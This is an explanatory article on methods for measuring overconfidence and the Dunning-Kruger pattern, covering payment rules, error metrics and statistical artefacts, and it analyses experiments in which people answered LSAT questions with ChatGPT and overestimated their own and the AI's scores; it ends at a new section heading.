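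Moore and Healy raise a different objection to confidence ratings. If someone is 90% sure of answers that are right 70% of the time, she may be overestimating her performance or be too certain of what she knows, and when each question has only two options, these errors are equivalent. Asking her to estimate how many answers she got right across a whole set of questions makes it easier to separate them. Researchers who collect both confidence ratings and these estimates should therefore report both.

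### Ranks and ranges

Moore and Healy distinguish three kinds of overconfidence. Overestimation is overrating one's own score, overplacement is overrating one's standing among other people, and overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate, whether the belief is too high, too low or right on average.

A question about rank cannot replace a question about score, because overestimation and overplacement can go in opposite directions. In the quiz experiment, participants also estimated the score of a randomly chosen earlier participant. On easy quizzes, they underestimated their own score but exaggerated their lead over the other person by 0.48 points. On hard quizzes, they overestimated their own score but placed themselves 1.36 points too low relative to that person. People know less about others' performance than about their own, so their guesses about others stay closer to what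 they expected before the quiz.

Researchers who ask about rank have to specify the comparison group, such as other people who used the same chatbot. They also have to decide how to count ties, which are common when an AI pushes everyone towards the same score. In the first experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, 59 of the 246 participants scored exactly 14 and 110 scored less. A person who scored 14 did better than 45% of the group and at least as well as 69%. Moore and Healy count a person as having beaten half of the others with the same score, which would put this person at about 57%.

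Rewards may also affect these judgements. Grieco and Hogarth cite an experiment by Hoelzl and Rustichini (2005) as evidence that overplacement can shrink when people make choices with money at stake instead of just giving an opinion.

To study overprecision, researchers can ask people for a range, such as one they are 90% sure will contain their own score. Researchers can learn little from a single range, but if 100 people give 90% ranges, about 90 should contain the real score. Moore and Healy asked participants for the probability of every score from 0 to 10, using 11 sliders that started at random positions so that the display did not suggest an answer. Across judgements about themselves and about the other participant, the ranges closest to 90% contained the actual score only 73% of the time. The figure was 55% before the quizzes and 86% just after them.

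### Paying for honest answers

People may give careless or boastful estimates if nothing depends on them, so some researchers pay for accurate ones. The payment rule then has to make an honest estimate the most profitable.

Fleming and colleagues applied the *probability matching rule* to each rated answer. The participant states a probability p of being correct, the true probability is s, and a computer draws a random number l between 0 and 1.

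- If l is below p, the payoff depends on the person's answer. She wins one point if it is right and loses one if it is wrong, so she can expect s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1 points.
- If l is above p, the payoff depends on a lottery that she wins with probability l. In these cases, l is on average halfway between p and 1, so her average chance of winning is (1 + p)/2. With one point to win or lose, she can expect 2 × (1 + p)/2 − 1 = p points.

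The first case has probability p and the second has probability 1 − p, so the expected payoff is:

p(2s − 1) + (1 − p)p = 2ps − p²

This equals s² − (p − s)², which is highest when p = s. If the true probability is 0.7, the expected payoffs are:

| Stated probability | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff in points | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

If the person says 0.9, she turns down lotteries that win 70% to 90% of the time and bets on an answer that wins only 70% of the time. If she says 0.5, she accepts lotteries with worse odds than her own answer. She does not know s, so her best choice is to state what she believes. Since she can only win or lose one point, this holds whether or not she likes taking risks.

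But a moderate misstatement costs very little. Each point was worth €0.15 in the experiment, so saying 0.9 instead of 0.7 cost an average of €0.006 per rating. Participants were unlikely to discover such a small difference on their own. The researchers explained possible outcomes until people understood why misreporting would cost them money, and let them practise with feedback on how the rule worked.

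The same rule can reward an overall estimate. The person estimates what percentage of the 20 questions she got right, and the computer picks one of her answers at random to serve as the bet. The chance that this answer is correct is her score divided by 20, so she does best by stating the average percentage she expects.

### Which number a reward encourages

Paying people for accurately estimating how many answers they got right is less straightforward, because they may be unsure of their score and different payment rules reward different summaries of what they believe. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that she got 18 right, a 30% chance that she got 16, and a 30% chance that she got only 10 because the chatbot may have been poor at this kind of question.

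A prize for the exact score pays off with the probability of the number she states, so she should state the likeliest score, 18.

If she loses money for every question by which her estimate is off, she should state the median of her beliefs about her score. Raising her estimate by one question brings it one closer to her score if her score is above the current estimate, and takes it one further away otherwise. She therefore gains by going higher as long as she sees less than a 50% chance that her score is at or below her current estimate. She sees a 30% chance that she scored 15 or less and a 60% chance that she scored 16 or less, so she should state 16.

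If the penalty grows with the square of the distance, she should state the mean of her beliefs. For an estimate k, the expected squared distance is the variance of her beliefs plus (k − mean)². She can't change the variance, and the second term is zero when k equals the mean, which is 0.4 × 18 + 0.3 × 16 + 0.3 × 10 = 15.

| Estimate | Chance of being exactly right | Average distance | Average squared distance |
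|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | **40%** | 3.0 | 20.4 |
| 16 | 30% | **2.6** | 12.4 |
| 15 | 0% | 3.0 | **11.4** |

The same beliefs can therefore lead to an estimate of 18, 16 or 15. If many people held these beliefs and the beliefs were accurate, a prize for guessing the exact score would produce an average signed error of +3, even though nobody had misjudged anything. That is almost as large as the 3.5-question overestimate in the first ChatGPT experiment. The example is deliberately lopsided, and real differences will often be smaller. But scores near the top of the scale have more room to fall than to rise, so a prize for the exact score may inflate estimates in studies where an AI helps people do well. Studies that report average signed error should instead reward people for estimating their mean score.

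People who receive no instructions also have to decide which number to report. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) recommends either telling forecasters in advance how they will be scored or asking them for a particular quantity, such as the mean. Gneiting simulated forecasts of a volatile asset price. A forecaster who knew how the price was generated and always stated its mean had an average absolute error of 0.97, while another who gave the same very low number every day had an error of 0.96. The informed forecaster scored slightly worse only because absolute error rewards stating the median. When that forecaster stated the median instead, the error fell to 0.86.

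When the rules for a prize are vague, people have to guess how to win it. In their second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues promised a bonus for estimates that closely matched the score, without precisely defining "closely". If that meant within two questions, the woman in the example would have the same 70% chance of winning with an estimate of 16, 17 or 18. Gigerenzer and colleagues offered some students 20 German marks or a bottle of champagne for the best performance in their group, but did not explain what "best" meant. Students who were offered a prize and not warned about overconfidence became more confident, though they got no more answers right. They may have thought the prize was for correct answers.

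Moore and Healy paid participants based on the probabilities they gave to every possible score. The payment in dollars was 1, plus twice the probability given to the actual score, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. If the woman above reports her beliefs honestly, she can expect $1.34. If she claims to be certain of 18, she can expect only $0.80. This rule avoids the choice between mean, median and most likely score, but a 20-question test would need 21 probabilities. Participants saw the formula and a plain explanation that they would earn the most by reporting their honest best guesses.

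Any reward for accurate predictions also gives people a reason to fail on purpose, since someone can predict a score of zero and then deliberately get one. In the quiz experiment, this would have earned $4 in a round, while a good quiz result could earn up to $25. Moore and Healy checked 492 easy quizzes and found 11 scores of 0 or 1, only three of which followed a prediction below 2. Researchers can do the same check by looking for very low predictions followed by very low scores on easy questions.

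### A question set for a 20-item study

The questions below are for a study that randomly assigns people to answer 20 test questions with a chatbot or alone. Everyone first reads three sample test questions from the same pool, without the answers. People in the chatbot group also try the chatbot on an unrelated request, so that they learn how to use it but not how accurate it is on the test. A randomly chosen half of each group then answers the "before" questions, and everyone answers the "after" questions.

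| Quantity | Before | After | Compare with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score with the AI | You can use the chatbot on all 20 questions. How many of your 20 final answers do you expect to be correct? | You could use the chatbot on all 20 questions. How many of your 20 final answers do you think are correct? | The person's score |
| Range | Give a lowest and a highest number so that you are 90% sure your score will be between them. | Give a lowest and a highest number so that you are 90% sure your score is between them. | The share of ranges that contain the score |
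| Own score without the AI | Imagine that you had no chatbot. How many of these 20 questions would you get right? | Imagine that you had had no chatbot. How many of these 20 questions would you have got right? | The average score of the group without AI |
| Rank | Think of 100 other people taking this test with the same chatbot. How many will score lower than you? | Think of 100 other people who took this test with the same chatbot. How many scored lower than you? | The person's rank, with ties split evenly |
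| The AI alone | Imagine that the chatbot answers each question once, with no human help. How many of the 20 will it get right? | Imagine that the chatbot had answered each question once, with no human help. How many of the 20 would it have got right? | The chatbot's average score over many runs |

The question about the AI comes last so that a high estimate for the chatbot does not pull up people's estimates of their own scores. The group without AI answers only the questions about score, range and rank, reworded to say that nobody has a chatbot. All answer fields start empty and accept only possible numbers.

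Below the questions about a score, participants read: "If several scores seem possible, give the average you would expect, not the single likeliest score." The bonus for a person's estimate of her own score is £2.00 minus half a penny times the squared distance from the real score, so she loses 2p if she is off by two questions and 50p if she is off by ten. If she gave estimates before and after the task, the computer picks one of them at random for payment. She also earns 10p for every correct answer. At these rates, she never benefits from deliberately getting a question wrong to match an earlier prediction, because getting one question closer to the prediction is worth less than 10p on average, even when the prediction is 20 questions off.

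## How to score estimates against performance

Researchers have several ways to measure how well people's estimates match their scores, and each leaves something out. Suppose five people each answer 20 questions and then estimate their scores.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 12 |
| Estimate | 14 | 15 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 15.4 |
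| Signed error | +6 | +5 | +3 | +2 | +1 | +3.4 |

The mean signed error is the sum of the errors divided by the number of people, here 17/5 = +3.4. The mean absolute error is also 3.4, because all five people overestimated.

The correlation and the slope show whether people with higher scores also give higher estimates. To calculate them, researchers take each person's distance from the average score and from the average estimate. Person 1 is 4 below the average score and 1.4 below the average estimate, so the product of these distances is 5.6. The five products add up to 14. The squared distances add up to 40 for the scores and 5.2 for the estimates.

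- Correlation = 14 / √(40 × 5.2) = 0.97
- Slope = 14 / 40 = 0.35

The correlation measures how close the five points are to a straight line, however steep or flat that line is. The slope measures how much the estimate rises, on average, with each additional correct answer, and it would be 1 if estimates rose as fast as scores. Here the scores span eight questions and the estimates only three, so the slope is low even though the estimates put the five people in almost the right order. The slope equals the correlation times the standard deviation of the estimates divided by that of the scores. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, warn that people often confuse a slope below 1 with a correlation below 1, although either can occur without the other.

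Two changes to the estimates show what each measure misses.

| Estimates | Mean signed error | Mean absolute error | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 15, 15, 16, 17 | +3.4 | 3.4 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| The same, each lowered by 3.4 | 0 | 1.7 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| Everyone says 12 | 0 | 2.4 | undefined | 0 |

Lowering every estimate by the same amount can remove the average error but leaves the correlation and slope unchanged, so neither measures general overestimation. If everyone estimates 12, the mean signed error is zero and the mean absolute error is smaller than in the original example, but the estimates no longer distinguish strong performers from weak ones. The correlation is undefined because the estimates do not vary. Researchers who drop undefined correlations from an average therefore leave out people whose estimates show no sensitivity to performance.

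The mean signed error also depends on how well people do. The line through the original five points is estimate = 11.2 + 0.35 × score. If an AI raised everyone's score by three questions and their estimates stayed on this line, the mean error would fall from +3.4 to about +1.5, although people would be no better at judging themselves. Moore and Healy's results fit this pattern, since people overestimated their scores on hard quizzes and underestimated them on easy ones. A smaller mean error in a group with higher scores is therefore weak evidence that the group is better at judging itself.

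### Whether people notice their own ups and downs

The correlation of 0.97 compares different people, so it does not show whether any of them would notice doing worse than usual. Person 1 may have given a low estimate because she generally thinks she is weak at reasoning, and she might have said 14 after a good test too. Researchers can only find out by asking the same person to estimate her score on several sets of questions.

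Suppose two people each complete three blocks of ten questions and estimate their score after every block.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker person's score | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Weaker person's estimate | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Stronger person's score | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Stronger person's estimate | 10 | 9 | 8 | 9 |

Both people overestimate by one question on average, and the stronger person gives higher estimates, but each person's estimates fall as their scores rise. The correlation between estimates and scores is therefore +0.54 across all six blocks but −1 within each person. To separate the two relationships, researchers subtract each person's average score and average estimate from their results in each block. The remaining differences show whether the person noticed changes in their own performance. Otomo and Kawachi applied this method to confidence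 ratings and found that only ratings made after the trials tracked changes in each person's own performance.

Repeated blocks help only if performance really changes between blocks. If every block is equally hard, a person's scores differ mostly by luck, and she may have little to notice. Researchers can mix easier and harder blocks without saying which is which. In a study with AI, they can also vary how often the AI is right. Longer blocks make each score more reliable but leave time for fewer blocks.

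A person can also have no average error and no sensitivity. In the dot-counting experiment by Fleming and colleagues, for example, this would be true of someone who always predicted her long-run accuracy of 71%. The researchers therefore also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and the Brier score has three parts:

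Brier score = outcome variance + calibration error − discrimination

The outcome variance depends only on how often the person is right. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each probability she states and the share of answers that are correct when she states it. Discrimination is how much that share varies between the probabilities she uses. Three people who all get 71% right could have these results:

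| What the person says | Outcome variance | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 71% | 0.206 | 0 | 0 | 0.206 |
| Always 100% | 0.206 | 0.084 | 0 | 0.290 |
| 90% on half the trials and 52% on the rest, correctly both times | 0.206 | 0 | 0.036 | 0.170 |

The person who always says 71% and the one who switches between 90% and 52% both have an average signed error of zero. Only the Brier score, which is lower for the second person, shows that they can tell likely successes from likely failures.

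For local confidence, researchers often measure sensitivity with the *area under the curve*, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose someone rates three correct answers at 90, 80 and 60 and two wrong ones at 70 and 50. The correct answer has the higher rating in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and is what someone gets by giving every answer the same rating. Adding ten points to every rating would not change the AUC, so the AUC cannot detect overconfidence. It also requires several correct and several wrong answers from each person.

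### The Dunning-Kruger pattern

In the five-person example, the lowest scorer overestimates by six questions and the highest by one. The psychologists Kruger and Dunning made this pattern famous with *Unskilled and unaware of it* (1999), in which they tested people on humour, grammar and logic. On average, participants in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile but put themselves at the 62nd.

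Kruger and Dunning argue that a lack of skill both leads people to wrong answers and keeps them from noticing that the answers are wrong. For example, someone who does not know a grammar rule will break it and see nothing wrong with her sentence.

Part of the gap comes from using ranks. Scientific American explains that people in the bottom quarter, by definition, do better than 12.5% of the group on average, however close everyone's scores are. The highest scorers thought they had done better than 68% of the others, so the self-ratings of the best and worst students differed by only six points. The overestimation was also much smaller when measured in correct answers. Across all participants, it was 1.9 of 20 questions in the grammar test and 0.4 in the logic test.

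The most common objection is that the pattern would appear even if weak and strong performers judged themselves equally well. In *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002), Krueger and Mueller proposed that the pattern comes from statistical regression combined with a general tendency to rate oneself above average. Regression means that estimates differ less between people than scores do. If everyone gives nearly the same optimistic estimate, it will be far too high for weak performers and about right for strong ones. Krueger and Mueller found that the errors of high and low scorers were no longer lopsided once they allowed for either regression or the above-average tendency. Kruger and Dunning replied that regression did not adequately explain their original data.

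The estimates in the five-person example are close to what Moore and Healy's weighted average would produce if all five people expected a score of about 17, gave that expectation a weight of 0.65, and had an accurate impression of how the test went. In this account, all five have equal insight into their performance.

### Why error and score are usually negatively correlated

Some researchers test for the Dunning-Kruger pattern by correlating people's signed errors with their scores. A negative correlation means that low scorers overestimate more. But the signed error is the estimate minus the score, and this subtraction alone tends to make the correlation negative.

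Let E be the estimate, P the score and D = E − P the error, with standard deviations sE, sP and sD, and let r be the correlation between estimate and score. The covariance of error and score is:

cov(D, P) = cov(E, P) − var(P) = r·sE·sP − sP²

To turn a covariance into a correlation, one divides it by both standard deviations, here sD and sP:

correlation of error and score = (r·sE − sP) / sD

This is negative when r·sE is smaller than sP, that is, when the slope is below 1. Since r cannot exceed 1, the correlation can be zero or positive only if estimates vary at least as much as scores, and they must vary much more if r is low.

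In the five-person example, sE is 1.14, sP is 3.16 and sD is 2.07, which gives a correlation of −0.99 between score and error (estimate minus score). This looks like very strong evidence for a Dunning-Kruger pattern, even though the estimates rank the five people almost perfectly by score. If people picked their estimates at random and the estimates varied as much as the scores, the correlation would be −0.71.

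The first ChatGPT experiment by Fernandes and colleagues shows that the correlation between error and score can be negative even when estimates vary more than scores. Estimates and scores correlated at r = 0.32, with standard deviations of 3.72 for estimates and 2.88 for scores. The standard deviation of the error was about 3.9, so the formula gives (0.32 × 3.72 − 2.88) / 3.9 = −0.43, the correlation they report. For this correlation to reach zero with the same r, the estimates would have needed a standard deviation of 9, which on a scale from 0 to 20 would mean almost everybody answering close to 0 or 20.

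Luck makes the correlation more negative. Suppose 100 people answer 20 questions, and each person knows they have a 60% chance of getting any question right. They all estimate 12, but their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.2. The 25 lowest scorers average about 9 and seem to overestimate by 3, while the 25 highest average about 15 and seem to underestimate by 3. In *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (The Psychologist), McIntosh and Della Sala call this "double dipping" because researchers use the same score to sort people by ability and to calculate their error.

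Researchers can remove this effect by using one set of questions to group people and another to score them. If they sort the 100 people by their scores on the odd-numbered questions, both the top and bottom groups will get about 60% of the even-numbered questions right, and the pattern will disappear. But this removes only the effect of luck. If people differ in ability but all give about the same optimistic estimate, weak performers will still overestimate more than strong ones.

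### Do low scorers have less insight?

A slope below 1 does not show whether low scorers judge themselves less well, so researchers have looked for other signs. In 2020, Gignac and Zajenkowski published two tests on data from 929 people who had taken an intelligence test and rated their own intelligence. If less able people have less insight, their self-ratings should scatter more widely around the regression line, and the relationship between ability and self-rating should be curved.

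Hiller (2023) recounts in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* that neither test supported the dual burden. In the Glejser test, ability and people's distance from the line had a correlation of −0.05, and a straight line described the relationship adequately. Gignac and Zajenkowski concluded that the effect is mostly a statistical artefact.

Hiller objects to how the researchers converted the self-ratings. Participants marked one of 25 boxes to show how intelligent they were compared with other people, and the researchers spread the boxes evenly over IQs from 40 to 160. Box 20 became an IQ of 135, which only about 1% of people exceed. Hiller thinks someone who marks box 20 more likely means that she is smarter than about 80% of people, which is an IQ of about 112. In his view, the conversion made overestimation look smaller among less intelligent people and larger among more intelligent ones,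 so it could have hidden a difference between the two groups.

Hiller did not test this on the data, but *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023) reports a re-analysis that used his conversion and again found no evidence for the effect, which answers his main objection. Hiller also mentions that Gignac himself later questioned whether the Glejser test is valid for this purpose.

Correa, Kneib and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Potential Heteroscedasticity in Psychological Data*, applied a different test to the same data and found that the scatter was uneven (p = 0.03). Both sides can therefore cite a significance test, but the unevenness in this sample was tiny. The test statistic implies that ability explains only about 0.5% of the variation in the squared distances from the line. The test also does not show by itself whether the scatter was wider among less able people.

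These studies also have limited bearing on estimates of test scores, because participants rated their general intelligence rather than estimating how many questions they had got right. If they had estimated that number, researchers would not have needed to convert their estimates, and the dispute over the 25 boxes would not have arisen.

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, asked people to estimate their number of correct answers. They repeated two of Kruger and Dunning's studies online, with 3,515 people answering 20 grammar questions and 3,543 answering 20 logic questions. On average, people scored 10.17 in grammar and estimated 12.49, and they scored 9.45 in logic and estimated 10.86. Fernandes and colleagues compared their ChatGPT users with this same logic group. Jansen and colleagues did not set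 out to answer Gignac and Zajenkowski, but their results bear on the same question.

In both of the models compared, people start with a belief about their ability and update it according to how many answers they think they got right. They misjudge whether an answer is right with probability ε, so ε = 0 means perfect knowledge and ε = 0.5 means guessing. When ε is above zero, people rely more on their initial belief, and the slope falls.

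In the simpler model, ε is the same for everyone. This already makes low scorers overestimate and high scorers overestimate less or underestimate. In the dual-burden model, ε falls as the score rises:

ε = ε₀ − α × (score / 20)

If α is above zero, low scorers are worse than high scorers at telling which of their answers are right. Their estimates therefore depend more on prior beliefs, and the line relating estimates to performance is flatter at the low end.

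The dual-burden model fitted better in both studies. For logic, the best-fitting values were ε₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.15, so someone who scored 5 would misjudge about 46% of their answers and someone who scored 15 about 39%. A curve also fitted both datasets better than a straight line, contrary to what Gignac and Zajenkowski found for intelligence. When Jansen and colleagues averaged the results by quartile, as earlier researchers had done, the two models looked almost the same. The team needed thousands of people and the full range of scores to distinguish the models.

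The statistical evidence for the dual-burden model is strong, but the model fits the data only slightly better than the simpler one, reducing the sum of squared errors by 1.0% for grammar and 1.6% for logic. Most of the Dunning-Kruger pattern in these data can therefore be explained without assuming that low and high scorers differ in insight. Even the dual-burden model's predictions of a person's estimate were typically off by almost four questions.

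The value of ε can also be interpreted in more than one way. Jansen and colleagues found that stronger prior beliefs produce much the same predictions as a higher ε, so low scorers may be worse at spotting their mistakes, or they may hold on to their earlier beliefs more firmly. The models differ most at very high and very low scores, which few people had.

*Skill and self-knowledge* measured insight more directly. McIntosh and colleagues gave 151 university students and graduates 48 visual puzzles to measure their skill, then another 90 on which they rated their confidence after every answer. They calculated errors only from the second set, so they didn't use the same answers to measure both skill and error. They also measured metacognitive sensitivity separately from metacognitive efficiency, which adjusts for how well a person does the task.

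Weaker performers had lower sensitivity, as Jansen and colleagues' model implies. But their efficiency was no lower, so they seem to have had less information to judge by but used it about as well as others did. They were also less confident than strong performers. When the researchers modelled how much task scores and insight each contributed to the Dunning-Kruger pattern, scores accounted for nearly all of it, which means weak performers overestimated more mainly because they scored lower.

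The remaining disagreement is partly about words. After Dunning defended the effect, McIntosh and Della Sala replied in The Psychologist that they had never denied the pattern, which they consider strong, but denied that it is evidence for the dual burden. A reported "Dunning-Kruger effect" may therefore mean that low scorers overestimated more, or that they had less insight. The first finding is common, but the second needs separate evidence. In the studies that looked for differences in insight, those differences explained little of the overestimation.

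### A model that separates bias from noise

Fernandes and colleagues use a two-parameter model to separate general overestimation from estimates that are too similar. In the model, each person has a skill θ. The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1, with Φ(0) = 0.5.

- True accuracy = Φ(θ)
- Perceived accuracy = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

The bias, b, shifts everyone's perceived skill up if positive and down if negative. The noise, σ, determines how strongly perceived accuracy follows true accuracy. If b = 0 and σ = 1, people perceive their accuracy correctly. If σ is above 1, perceived accuracy moves towards 50% and differs less between people.

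Someone whose true accuracy is 30% has a θ of −0.52. With b = 0.25 and σ = 1.8, her perceived accuracy is Φ((−0.52 + 0.25) / 1.8) = Φ(−0.15), or 44%. These values of b and σ are close to what Fernandes and colleagues estimated for people without AI. Their estimates for people using ChatGPT were close to b = 0.45 and σ = 1.

| True accuracy | Perceived with b = 0.25, σ = 1.8 | Perceived with b = 0.45, σ = 1 |
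|---|---|---|
| 30% | 44% | 47% |
| 50% | 56% | 67% |
| 80% | 73% | 90% |
| 90% | 80% | 96% |

With the larger σ, people whose true accuracy is below about 62% overestimate and people above it underestimate. With σ = 1, everyone overestimates.

The model treats a person's actual score as a random count out of 20 that depends on their true accuracy, and their estimated score as one that depends on their perceived accuracy. Someone whose true accuracy is 60% can therefore score 9 through bad luck without being modelled as less able. This makes the model more informative than correlating errors with scores, which mixes luck with ability.

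Fernandes and colleagues say that a Dunning-Kruger effect requires b above 0 and σ above 1. This definition is narrower than the usual pattern, in which low scorers overestimate more than high scorers. The column with σ = 1 shows that pattern but doesn't meet the definition. Someone with a true accuracy of 30% overestimates by 17 percentage points and someone with 90% by only 6, because there is less room above 90%.

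A σ above 1 is also not evidence of a dual burden, because the model gives everyone in a group the same σ and so cannot show that weak performers have less insight than strong ones. A σ above 1 means only that estimates in the whole group differ less than they should. A test of the dual burden would need a σ that depends on skill, as ε does in the model by Jansen and colleagues.

Groups are hard to compare on b or σ alone, because perceived accuracy depends on b divided by σ. At a true accuracy of 50%, b = 0.45 gives a perceived accuracy of 67% if σ = 1 but 60% if σ = 1.8. It is therefore safer to compare the model's predictions of perceived accuracy at several levels of true accuracy, as in the table.

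The formula also has no term for differences in optimism between equally able people. If two people both have a true accuracy of 60%, but one always gives high estimates and the other always gives low ones, the model counts the difference as chance or as a difference in skill, which can distort σ. Researchers who collect several blocks from each person could fit a separate b for each person.

### Ceilings and narrow score ranges

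Someone who got 18 of 20 right can overestimate by at most 2 but underestimate by up to 18. Suppose her impression of her score is equally likely to be four too high or four too low. She will then think she got either 22 or 14, but she has to enter 20 instead of 22. Her average estimate is 17, so she seems to underestimate by 1 even though her impressions are right on average. Near the bottom of the scale, the limit at 0 makes people seem to overestimate.

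Magnus and Peresetsky argue that the limits of the grading scale can produce the whole Dunning-Kruger pattern. They asked 665 economics students to predict their statistics grade, out of 100, halfway through an exam. In their model, a prediction is the real grade plus random error, but must stay between 0 and 100. Low scorers then overestimate on average and high scorers underestimate, even if both groups have the same insight into their performance.

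The limits explain less of these data than Magnus and Peresetsky suggest. When they fitted the model to the individual predictions, the random error had a standard deviation of 12.7 points, about as large as the students' actual errors. The model then matched the averages for weak students but fit those for strong students less well. It came very close for both groups only with a standard deviation of 29.6, more than twice the size of the actual errors. The average grade was also only 39.8, so most students were far from the upper limit.

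Ceilings may matter more when an AI helps people do well and many of them estimate 19 or 20 out of 20. Fernandes and colleagues treated estimates of 20 as *censored*, meaning that the person might have gone higher if the scale had allowed it. This helps in models, such as Magnus and Peresetsky's, where the impression behind an estimate can exceed the maximum. But a count out of 20 can't exceed 20, so the chance of "20 or more" is the same as the chance of exactly 20, and censoring by itself should change nothing. It is safer to use questions hard enough to keep most estimates below the maximum, and researchers should report how many people gave the highest possible estimate.

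An AI can also make people's scores more alike, which changes several measures even if people judge themselves the same way as before. Suppose estimates rise by 0.4 for each additional correct answer and vary around that line with a standard deviation of 3.

| Standard deviation of scores | Slope | Correlation of estimate and score | Correlation of error and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.43 | −0.58 |
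| 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.23 | −0.34 |

When the spread of scores halves, people's estimates seem less sensitive and the Dunning-Kruger pattern weaker, even though the relationship between estimates and scores has not changed. Researchers who compare groups with and without AI should therefore report the slope and the standard deviations as well as the correlations. Dividing people into quarters does not help when many have the same score. In the first ChatGPT experiment, the bottom quarter contained 110 of the 246 participants and the top quarter contained 22.

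The slope is less affected by a narrow range, but luck still lowers it. With an average accuracy of 65% on 20 questions, luck can produce a variance of up to 20 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 4.55. The variance of the scores in that experiment was 2.88² = 8.29, so up to 55% of it may have come from luck. In the logic study by Jansen and colleagues, where scores varied more, the same calculation gives up to 39%.

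If people knew their ability perfectly but could not tell when they had been lucky, the slope would equal the share of the variance in scores that is not due to luck. For the ChatGPT users, that slope would be 0.45 if luck played the largest possible part, and their actual slope was 0.41. A low slope in a group with similar scores can therefore be mostly the result of a short test. With 80 questions instead of 20, luck would account for much less of the variance, and the slope for people who know their ability perfectly would rise to about 0.77.

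## Two experiments with ChatGPT on law school admission questions

Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, calls the two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues the most direct test so far of how AI affects self-assessment. The study first appeared as a preprint, then in *Computers in Human Behavior*, online in October 2025 and in the February 2026 issue. The detailed figures below come from the preprint. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, reports the same sample sizes and rounded averages from the journal version.

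Both experiments used the 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) that Jansen and colleagues had used. In the first, 246 people in the United States saw each question on the left of the screen and ChatGPT (GPT-4o) on the right. A button copied the question and its answer options for pasting into the chat. After sending the required message and reading the reply, participants chose an answer and rated their confidence on a slider from "unsure" to "certain". They made their predictions before the researchers introduced the task, and answered the prediction questions again, in the past tense, after completing it.

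### Experience did not reduce the error

Before the test, participants predicted that they would answer 15.96 of the 20 questions correctly, on average. They answered 12.98 correctly, but afterward estimated 16.50. Their average overestimate therefore grew from 3.0 to 3.5 questions.

Their average estimate was higher than anyone's actual score. The highest score was 16 correct answers, which all 22 people in the top group got. The quarters below are unequal in size because of tied scores.

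| | Lowest scorers (110 people) | Second group (59) | Third group (55) | Highest scorers (22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 10.82 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| Prediction | 15.49 | 16.17 | 16.33 | 16.82 |
| Estimate after the test | 15.35 | 17.39 | 17.40 | 17.68 |
| Error before | +4.7 | +2.2 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| Error after | +4.5 | +3.4 | +2.4 | +1.7 |

The lowest scorers hardly changed their estimates, while everyone else raised theirs by about one question. These higher scorers may have noticed that the test was going well, but their predictions were already too high, so raising them increased their error.

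People on average scored slightly lower than ChatGPT alone, but 136 of the 246 (55%) beat its average, which Fernandes and colleagues see as a sign of synergy in some individuals. This is little evidence that people improved on ChatGPT's answers, because its score varies from run to run, and someone who copied its answers would beat its average about half the time.

### Misjudging oneself or misjudging the AI

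Someone who copies every answer from the AI will overestimate her own score if she overestimates the AI's accuracy. Many participants worked roughly like this. By their own accounts, 145 of the 246 relied heavily on the chatbot, copying in questions and accepting its answers without much checking. They averaged 13.0 correct answers but estimated 16.8.

Participants also overestimated the AI. Before the test, they thought it would get 16.5 questions right by itself, and afterwards they estimated 17.7. Its measured average was 13.65, so the later estimate was 4.1 too high. That is more than enough to account for the 3.5 questions by which people overestimated their own scores.

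The estimates for the AI include some impossible numbers above 20, but these don't seem to explain the result. In the second and fourth groups in the table above (81 people in total), the answers vary by a plausible amount both before and after the test. These people's average estimate of their own score with the AI rose from 16.3 to 17.5, and their average estimate for the AI rose from 16.4 to 17.8. The two estimates were nearly the same and rose together.

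This fits the idea that people judged their own scores largely by judging the AI, but does not prove it. Fernandes and colleagues do not report whether the people who overrated the AI most also overrated themselves most, though their data are public, so other researchers could check. The influence could also run the other way, since someone who finds her submitted answers convincing may raise her estimates for both herself and the AI. Overrating the AI cannot be the only reason people overestimate their scores on these questions, because people who worked without AI in the second experiment also overestimated theirs.

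On average, people's estimates of how many questions they would get right without ChatGPT barely changed after working with it, from 11.64 before the test to 11.61 afterwards. Both figures are about 2.2 higher than the 9.45 that Jansen and colleagues' participants scored, but two questions lower than the 13.62 that people who worked alone in the second experiment estimated for themselves. People may give more modest estimates when they imagine working alone than when they have just done so. The comparison is loose, though, because the two experiments recruited different people and only the second rewarded accurate estimates.

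Fernandes and colleagues also compare people who used ChatGPT in different ways, and conclude that this made no difference to their scores or the accuracy of their estimates. But the 53 people who used ChatGPT only to check their own answers have a reported average score of 10.5, well below the other groups. The group averages combine to an overall average of 12.5 instead of 12.98, so at least one average or group size is probably wrong. Swapping the entries for this group and the 17 people with unclear or no use would bring the overall average much closer to 12.98, and the people who checked their own answers would then score about as well as the rest.

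### People without AI overestimated just as much

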